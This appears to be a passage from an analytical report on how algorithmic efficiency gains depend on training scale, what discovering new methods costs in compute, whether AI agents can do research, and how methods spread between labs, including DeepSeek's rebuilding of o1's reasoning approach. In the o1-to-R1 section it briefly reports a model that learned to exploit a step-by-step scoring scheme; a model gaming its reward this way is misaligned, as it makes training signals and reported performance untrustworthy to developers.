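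This problem affects the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated more than it affects Scher's catch-up rates. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods help all models of a given year by the same factor, and their data cover the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the gap between the two designs widened as training compute grew, their estimate would include that widening as progress over time. Scher's rates track the least training compute any model has used to reach a fixed capability, and larger training runs alone cannot lower that minimum.

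### Tests on other methods

*LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also divides methods by whether they need scale. It calls a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot in large runs but helps little or even does harm in small ones. It classes the transformer (a gain of 20× to 50×), mixture-of-experts models (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (4.8× to 7×) as compute-dependent. It classes rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7× each.

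These estimates come from published results, but the team also ran its own tests on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. In the paper's results, combining three compute-independent methods gave a 3.5× gain on a model of about 50 million parameters and a 1.8× gain on one of about 110 million. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay by one of the researchers, also gives the 3.5× figure but describes a model of about 165 million parameters.

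| Method | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| These two plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention speeds up training on existing chips without changing the calculation, so it adds almost nothing to these figures. Multi-query attention and sparse attention reduce the memory or the work that a transformer needs to compare words. Both made training less efficient at both model sizes, but the loss was smaller on the larger model, which fits the compute-dependent label.

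The compute-independent methods gave smaller gains on the larger model, so in these tests they favoured small runs. But Foley and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000. Methods that mainly speed up early training would look better in these tests than in full runs, and two model sizes so close together can't establish a trend. The experiments don't support the stronger claim in Josephson's essay that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. That figure depends on the published estimates, which mostly show how large a gain was at one scale, not whether it grew with scale.

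Mixture-of-experts models are a better-documented case. They divide part of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of text, so the model can have many parameters without using much compute per word. Gundlach's team treated the gain as the same at every scale and no more than 2×, citing studies that ended in 2023 or found little benefit in fair comparisons. They left a proper test for later work.

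More recent research suggests that this estimate was too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which run all their parameters on every word. It found that the advantage of running a smaller share of the experts grows with the compute budget, and its scaling law also predicted results outside the range used to fit it. Forethought, a research organisation, reports in its August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the estimated gain is about 7× at 10^22 FLOP, while another study puts it at 20× at only 10^20 FLOP. The size of the gain differs between the studies, but it grows with scale in each.

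Chen and colleagues found that the gains from two newer changes to the transformer depended much less on scale. One rescales the signal partway through the network and adds back the output of an earlier layer, with almost no extra computation. Its gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.12× at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25× at 10^20. The other starts training with fewer layers, then copies the middle ones partway through to make the network deeper. Together, the two changes gave a gain of 1.30× at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55× at 10^20.

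They then tested the prediction on a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest run in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. The gain at that size was about 1.8×, and they project 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP. If the projection holds, a developer with a tenth of that compute would get about 2.4×.

### Weak points in the case for scale dependence

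Gundlach's team ran experiments only up to about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and ran the final versions in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, calls extending the results to 10^23 FLOP a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. He adds that the degree of scale dependence could change with scale.

Small errors in the exponents can change the estimate greatly over such a distance. The team tested this by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so the conclusion about their share is firmer than the estimate of the total.

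The LSTM's settings may also not have been the best possible. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design and checked that a deeper LSTM did no better. They accept that better settings could still reduce the gap or change the exponent.

When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified transformers with settings tuned for the standard version, its exponent improvement disappeared. A similar mistake with the LSTM would make the transformer's advantage look too large. Better tuning probably wouldn't remove the whole advantage, since developers stopped using LSTMs in large language models, but the exact exponent is less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest.

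The experiments measured loss, which is how well a model predicts text, and kept the training data fixed. They therefore leave out post-training and any gains from better data, which is a rival explanation for much of the measured progress. Ho thinks data explains recent progress better. He wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An old method's growing advantage can't explain that improvement, because the advantage grows only when training runs get larger.

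The comparison of GPT-2 and nanochat in the previous section is also evidence that small training runs can benefit from efficiency gains. Both models are transformers and small by today's standards, yet better methods and data cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by about a hundredfold over seven years. The four changes to the transformer that Gundlach's team reversed gave a combined gain of 1.33×, and Chinchilla scaling adds little at that size. Most of the saving must therefore come from things their experiments did not cover, such as better data, more efficient use of chips and better training settings.

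Gains from post-training may depend more on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that pass an automatic check, so it must succeed some of the time before it can improve. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has published a formula for how the gain grows with compute, and Forethought considers the question deeply uncertain.

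A method can also help small developers more than leading ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training text helped small runs but became less useful as compute rose, until using all the text was best.

### What a small developer gets

Even today's small training runs are far larger than those in these experiments. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, took nearly a million times as much compute as Gundlach's largest run. If its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, a group with 1,700 H100s, about a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity, could perform 10^24 FLOP in roughly 17 days and 10^18 FLOP in under two seconds.

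The reconstruction by Gundlach's team also sets the frontier lower than most people would. It follows the trend across many notable models rather than the largest ones, so its frontier is only close to 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and 2025, according to Ho. GPT-4 had already passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Many developers with little compute by today's standards can therefore train models at the scale where the team finds gains of thousands of times.

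The table applies the published fits to runs of three sizes, measured by the compute the older method would use. The transformer figures are only rough because they extend the curves far beyond the experiments.

| Change | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | about 390× | about 1,400× | about 2,700× |
| Chinchilla scaling instead of Kaplan's rule | 3.4× | 18× | 46× |
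| Chen and colleagues' modified transformer | 2.0× | 2.4× | 2.7× |

The transformer saves half as much compute at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^25, but the saving is still more than a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller run keeps over 90% of the gain. The gain from Chinchilla scaling shrinks more, because it appears only in large runs, but a smaller developer following Kaplan's rule would also have wasted less compute. Both methods are public, and anyone who trains a language model today can use them.

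A developer that wants to match an existing model benefits further, because its saving is the one at the compute that capability used to require, even if its own budget is much smaller. In the worked example, a result that took 10,000 units of compute with the old method takes 100 with the new one. A developer with 100 units gets the full hundredfold saving, although it would never have had enough compute for the original run. The waiting-time formula should therefore use the rate at the scale of the target capability. A developer would fall short of that rate if it could not get the method to work, for example because doing so requires test runs beyond its budget.

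Scale dependence hurts a follower more if it relies on future progress continuing at the measured rate. Using the first version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, when compute was growing, with a gain of 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The first gain is about 3.5× a year and the second about 1.9×. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about 1.8 years for efficiency gains to make up the difference at the faster rate, and 3.6 years at the slower one. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which can't happen again.

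The slower rate is probably too pessimistic for a follower today, since it would train at a scale far above 10^18 FLOP and the calculation excludes data and post-training. Mixture-of-experts models may already save about 7× in compute at 10^22 FLOP, compared with the fixed 2× used in the calculation. Alibaba's model is a mixture-of-experts model, with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active at a time. Developers who adapt open-weight models can also benefit from scale-dependent methods without a large training run, because someone else has already done the pre-training.

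## Do new algorithms require frontier-scale experiments?

Anyone can use a scale-dependent method once it is public, but first a researcher needs to have the idea, show that it works in a small test, and confirm that it still works in a training run of realistic size. Ideas take little compute, and early tests often fit on a few chips. If confirmation takes a run close to the size of those used for the largest models, developers with little compute can suggest new methods, but only the leading developers can confirm them. If small tests predict results at large scale well enough, a developer with few chips can do all of the work itself.

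### What published methods cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated how much compute past discoveries took. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models with unusually detailed documentation, or in the earlier models they built on. For each method, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models the researchers trained for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips where the paper gave it.

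The transformer's inventors ran all their experiments on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Barnett estimates that these experiments, including tests of alternative designs, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The table gives some of his other estimates, with hardware speed expressed in H100 equivalents.

| Method | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
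| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | under 0.1 |
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1 |
| PTD-P (divides one training run among many chips) | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | not reported |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | not reported |

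Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible amount of computation. Most of these do an existing calculation faster or with less memory, so researchers can check them in a few training steps. Those steps may still require hundreds of chips, which is a different obstacle for a small developer.

Without those nine, the compute behind each new method grew about 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. Hardware speed grew about 2.1× a year, but chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more money. The largest training runs grew faster, at the 4.2× a year that Gundlach's team uses, so the experiments became smaller relative to the models they were meant to improve.

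Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival states probably have enough chips for current research despite US export controls.

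The dates of the methods weaken this conclusion. In Barnett's full list, all 21 methods that took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute, appeared before 2024. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Barnett projects that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued, and suggests that limits at that level might slow progress.

These amounts are still small for a company. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by assuming that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, the transformer experiments would cost about $90 today, the most expensive project in the catalogue about $870,000, and a project of 10^24 FLOP about $2.2 million. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D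 compute in a year. But a university group with eight H100s would need nearly two years to run a typical 2024 project.

The catalogue counts only experiments reported in successful papers. It leaves out failed ideas, early trials and the earlier research each paper built on, so Barnett describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The discoveries could have required less than his figures, because researchers with less compute might have been more economical. If nine out of ten projects failed and each failure cost as much as a success, the most expensive success would cost about $8.7 million including the failures, and MiniMax's budget would pay for about 16 of them.

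Three other omissions are harder to correct for. Closed laboratories, which work at the largest scales, may use methods that took far more compute to develop. Barnett also excludes post-training, where experiments have usually used less compute, though companies now spend increasing amounts of compute on reinforcement learning. Few of the papers tested whether their methods held up at large scale. Later research often did, but the totals don't include its compute.

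### From a small test to a large run

Small tests can overstate or understate a method's value. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, notes that on some benchmarks models score no better than chance unless their training budget is large, so a small test would give no information about a method that later proves valuable. As the previous section described, sparse attention made the small models in Foley and colleagues' tests less efficient, even though published results credit it with large gains at scale.

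A method's effect can also reverse between a small model and a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that improved an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then moved to one with 22 million. Blending pairs of training pictures lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small classifier but raised it by 0.77 points in the larger one. The agent kept the old settings until a person told it to check them again. The larger classifier also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so model size was not the only change.

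Josephson argues that the most valuable methods need large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and expects export controls to slow their discovery. His main example, the transformer, counts against the first claim. He treats it as the largest of these advances, yet its inventors tested it with 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and it already outperformed the alternatives.

Small experiments can reveal some gains that grow with scale. If a gain grows steadily, researchers can measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate. Gundlach's team saw the transformer's steeper curve in runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, although they knew in advance what to look for. Some gains need hardly any experiment. For example, an engineer can calculate how much memory multi-query attention saves in a model of any size.

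OpenAI also succeeded in predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. However, it was predicting how one training recipe would behave at a larger size. Choosing between two recipes is harder, because the difference between them may be only a few per cent, which can be smaller than the prediction error.

The Muon optimizer began in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time (METR, 2026). Large developers have since adopted it widely. But METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also warns that judging some pre-training methods accurately may require a large run costing millions of dollars.

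Josephson discusses an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson points out that progress has not slowed even though the world can do fewer runs at the true frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. With this reply, Josephson gives up the claim that discovery needs frontier-scale runs, but leading laboratories keep a different advantage because they can run many more medium-sized experiments.

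### A direct test of small experiments

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small a language model can be and still give useful results. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on a model with 268 million. That model has about eight times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit and needs about 60 times as much compute, because the amount of training text grows with model size.

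The predictions were accurate only after extensive tuning of the settings researchers choose before each run, such as the size of each training step. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

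Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, which is a plausible reason why researchers have found small experiments unreliable. If they try only a few combinations, they may reject a good method because they gave it bad settings. Models of 4 million parameters train in under an hour on a single chip, so a university group can do hundreds of runs. It can then scale up with less tuning.

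The method has a limited range. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate random samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away. Predictions far from the data depend mainly on the loss that would remain however large the model became, which is hard to estimate well from small models.

Lourie and colleagues tested whether the approach could settle a real question: whether a transformer's normalisation layers should go before or after each block of computation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to decide in favour of placing them before. Lourie's team ran 1,151 versions of one design and 384 of the other at three sizes. Together, these runs used about as much compute as five runs of a single billion-parameter model.

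Lourie and colleagues found that the "before" design was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes they tested. Beyond those sizes, "before" stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs would end up with the same remaining loss, but "after" eventually appeared to win if the remaining loss could differ. They chose "before" after weighing all the evidence, but they already knew which design the field had settled on, which a team comparing two new designs would not.

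If the sixtyfold range in compute also holds for larger models, which nobody has shown, it suggests what confirmation might cost. A developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP would need tests of around 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $37,000 each at the rates used above. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, each test would be a hundred times larger and cost about $3.7 million. A developer with little compute can therefore afford to confirm methods for the models it can train, but it would struggle to show that they work at the scale of the leaders' next models.

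Lourie and colleagues limit their claims to changes in model design. Their approach assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which holds only while the training data stays the same. Developers use small models to choose data, for example by testing different mixtures of sources, but they lack an equally dependable way to predict the results at scale. This is a serious gap if, as Ho believes, better data explains more of recent progress than better algorithms.

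### How much compute goes to experiments

The companies' spending is evidence of how much experimentation they think they need. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released. The figures for MiniMax and Zhipu AI come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

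| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu AI | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

Besides experiments on new methods, "everything else" includes producing synthetic data, training models the company never released, and running tests to prepare for a final run. The shares are also uncertain because outsiders estimated the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, but that figure is probably too low because it still counts the research behind them. The shares measure spending, and they would look different in FLOP because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run.

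Even so, OpenAI had about 24 times as much to spend outside final runs as Zhipu and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. It could try more ideas, test each at a larger size, and tolerate more failures. MiniMax and Zhipu also spent most of their research compute outside final runs, which suggests that experiments are useful for more than discovering new methods.

Adopting a published method can take as much compute as inventing it. Barnett's catalogue includes fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text and is useful for writing code. The researchers who introduced it in 2022 used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check the method for its own models.

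A shortage of compute matters less if a company can make up for it with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far companies can do this, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how readily companies replace one with the other when their relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means the two can largely stand in for each other, while zero means companies need them in fixed proportions.

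Their answer depended on how they defined compute. When they counted all research compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, because companies bought far more compute per employee as it became cheaper relative to salaries. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its best models, they estimated −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A talented team could make up for many missing chips under the first estimate, but hardly any under the second.

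The second estimate has the more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training each year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's accounts, which use a narrower definition of training, put research and other development work at several times the cost of final runs. Both estimates rest on 27 observations from four companies, so neither is strong evidence about what a company with a tenth of the compute can do.

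### Does scarcity make developers more inventive?

Some writers think that a shortage of chips can help a laboratory by forcing it to look for efficient methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives DeepSeek as an example, because it trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But a chip company that loses its foreign suppliers gains customers at home, which gives it a reason to invest that an AI laboratory with too few chips doesn't have. The DeepSeek example also can't show what its researchers would have invented with more compute.

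Barnett expects researchers with tight compute limits to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and choose methods that suit smaller training runs. Scarcity would change what they discover, but not necessarily how much. Some of those methods would help a follower at its own scale but be of little use to the leaders or in a race at the frontier.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI finds that scarce compute gives laboratories no overall advantage. Laboratories with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas, but they can run fewer experiments and find it harder to recruit. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and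 Google.

That record is weaker evidence for the importance of compute than it seems. Google had plenty of chips in 2017, but the transformer experiments used eight of them, so money, staff and freedom for researchers may have mattered more. In Barnett's catalogue, universities produced seven of the 36 methods, including AdamW and FlashAttention. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3, though developers tend to cite their own work. Laboratories with less compute clearly make useful discoveries, but there is no good evidence that they make them faster than the leaders. Epoch AI judges that they are probably slower, which seems reasonable because the leaders can run many more experiments.

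### When AI agents do the research

AI agents could change this balance because they also run on chips. A company with few chips can now at least hire good researchers. If agents did the research, the company would need compute to run them as well as the experiments.

A follower with less compute than the leader would fall further behind if agents replaced research staff. Suppose research output is the square root of experiment compute multiplied by the square root of research labour. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and an equally good staff produces about 32% as much as the leader. If agents replace the staff and the follower can run only a tenth as many as the leader, its output falls to 10% of the leader's. The square roots are only an illustration, but the follower's relative output would also fall with other positive exponents.

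Each additional agent may contribute less than the last. Philip Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and recombining the results could limit what millions of automated researchers achieve. If the agents' total labour grew only with the square root of their number, the follower in the example would produce 18% as much as the leader instead of 10%.

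The need for experiments may also slow the leading developer. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economic formula in which labour and compute are moderately hard to substitute for each other. With one common choice of values, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Epoch AI adds that scale-dependent methods may be a particular obstacle, since automated researchers would still need larger runs to benefit from them.

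AI laboratories already report large effects from their own AI tools. Anthropic says its Mythos model increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold, and its staff estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold, according to figures METR collected. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, however, and METR urges caution about the self-reported gains. Only 4 of 18 people in an Anthropic survey thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the tools around it. At OpenAI, the share of working days on which contributors to its Codex software merged code that took very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year, according to Epoch AI.

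METR measured research ability more directly by letting agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. It spent more than $10,000 on agent runs and calculated the break-even budget, above which human researchers would be better value. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. For the best performers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the break-even budget was up to about $3,000, equivalent to a gain of a little over 1%.

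Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had four H100 machines available at all times, and stronger models have come out since then. Still, cheaper research labour would probably leave most of the cost in place, even on a task where a single training run takes less than two minutes.

Agents can also help small developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 improvements that together made a larger but still modest model train 11% faster. An agent like this could do the hundreds of tuning runs that Lourie and colleagues recommend and that few researchers have had the patience to do by hand.

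A compute-poor developer can rent such agents from a leading company or run an open-weight model instead of training its own. But it can usually run fewer of them than a leader can, and a leader may keep its strongest models for its own staff. Epoch AI describes the present gains from AI-assisted research as noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

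## How do discoveries spread, and how much stays private?

A developer that lacks the compute to discover a method may still learn it from someone else. Methods spread through papers, open-weight models, staff moves and theft, and through engineers who see a rival's product working and rebuild it. Most of these routes pass on only part of the knowledge, and all of them take time, which the waiting times calculated earlier do not include.

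### Papers and open-weight models

Papers are the cheapest way for discoveries to spread. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to predict the rewards. DeepSeek researchers removed the second model in their version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training instead answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), recommends GRPO for training large models with limited resources.

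A published method may still need private know-how to work well. When DeepSeek compared the PPO and GRPO algorithms on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse with the default setting in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO after researchers tuned that setting. PPO is public, but a developer that kept the default would have underrated it.

Open-weight releases reveal more than most papers, because outsiders can inspect the model's design and run it. DeepSeek also published a detailed technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI used the report to calculate V3's pre-training compute as 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Other companies used V3's design. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven months after V3, with an architecture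 inspired by DeepSeek's, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025). Some observers had doubted that start-ups with less capital could repeat DeepSeek's approach.

Universities and volunteers tried to reproduce R1 itself. DeepSeek had released the model's weights and the code for running it, so outsiders had to rebuild the training process from the paper. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes three of these projects. Open-R1, run by the company Hugging Face, aimed to reproduce the whole process. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied small models, and TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was an attempt at a low-cost version. By May 2025 there were enough such projects for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described the best design of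 the algorithm and its rewards as still an open question.

DeepSeek's early trials suggest a limit to what the smallest groups can reproduce. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve scores on a hard mathematics exam when researchers started from models with 7 billion or 16 billion parameters, but it did with models of 32 billion or more. A university can download a base model of that size, but training it takes many more chips than a small demonstration does.

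### Staff moves and theft

Researchers who change employer can bring knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which ideas failed. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, as an example. Developers with less compute also lose people. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* marks at least five contributors, none of them in the core group, as having left the company. Many academics join companies with far more chips than their universities, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. There is no good estimate of how much compute a new recruit's knowledge saves.

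In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, which would help a company run a large cluster but would be of little use to a group with eight chips. The conviction does not establish that any rival used the files to train a better model.

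### From o1 to R1 in four months

Engineers can also rebuild a method after a competitor shows that it works. OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught its o1 model to use a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Performance rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematics students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The announcement included a few sample chains of thought but gave no details of the algorithm, rewards, training data or model size. OpenAI also hid the raw chains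 of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Competitors therefore learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning would work, but not what to reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes several failed attempts. The team tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. They also tried the kind of tree search that Google DeepMind had used in its Go programs. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team struggled to train the model meant to guide the search.

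DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler approach, rewarding the model for a correct final answer in the right format without grading its reasoning. Fixed rules checked most answers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added further training stages because the output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

The finished model was close to o1 on mathematics and programming but well behind on factual recall. The table uses DeepSeek's results for R1 and OpenAI's for the December 2024 version of o1.

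| Benchmark | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI found that o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks with results for both models. It thought o1 was probably slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own models do well.

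The four months DeepSeek took to rebuild o1's method after its announcement are a poor estimate of how long an average follower would need to rebuild a secret method. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and building a strong base model like V3 is most of the difficulty. GRPO also predates o1. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make DeepSeek's real lag longer than four months. Epoch AI also repeats a second-hand report that Anthropic rebuilt the method about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, four months was slow for a leading laboratory.

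### What remains disputed about R1

Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10^25, a tenfold difference. The o1 figure, which Epoch AI calls a "speculative guesstimate", is based on the assumptions that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training. OpenAI has never published an absolute figure, as The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* points out.

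The R1 estimate is much firmer, although the reinforcement learning part is probably too high. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that part at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that the model wrote 65,536 answers in each training step. DeepSeek's revised paper gives 512 (16 answers to each of 32 questions). If Epoch AI's other assumptions were right, reinforcement learning took about a hundredth of the estimated compute. R1's total would fall only to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because nearly all of it is pre-training, and the gap with o1 would still be roughly tenfold.

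DeepSeek reports that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. The two main reinforcement learning runs used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for less than 12 days in total. These figures exclude failed attempts, earlier experiments on smaller models, and the pre-training of V3, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $5.3 million. A company that already had a comparable base model and knew the training method could have afforded to repeat the final steps, but it is unknown how much DeepSeek spent developing that method.

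People also dispute whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models as well as from OpenAI's idea. DeepSeek maintains that it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have indirectly absorbed some of those models' abilities.

DeepSeek tested whether its method depended on such material by applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own assistant version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model that has never seen o1's output. But the experiment can't show how much V3 gained from text by older OpenAI models, and the small model still scored far below R1.

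### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

Academics had done something similar with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. About seven months after DeepMind demonstrated it, a small team published a rival, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the broad design, including the type of input and some of the main components, but not the detailed architecture, what the model was trained to minimise, or DeepMind's training techniques.

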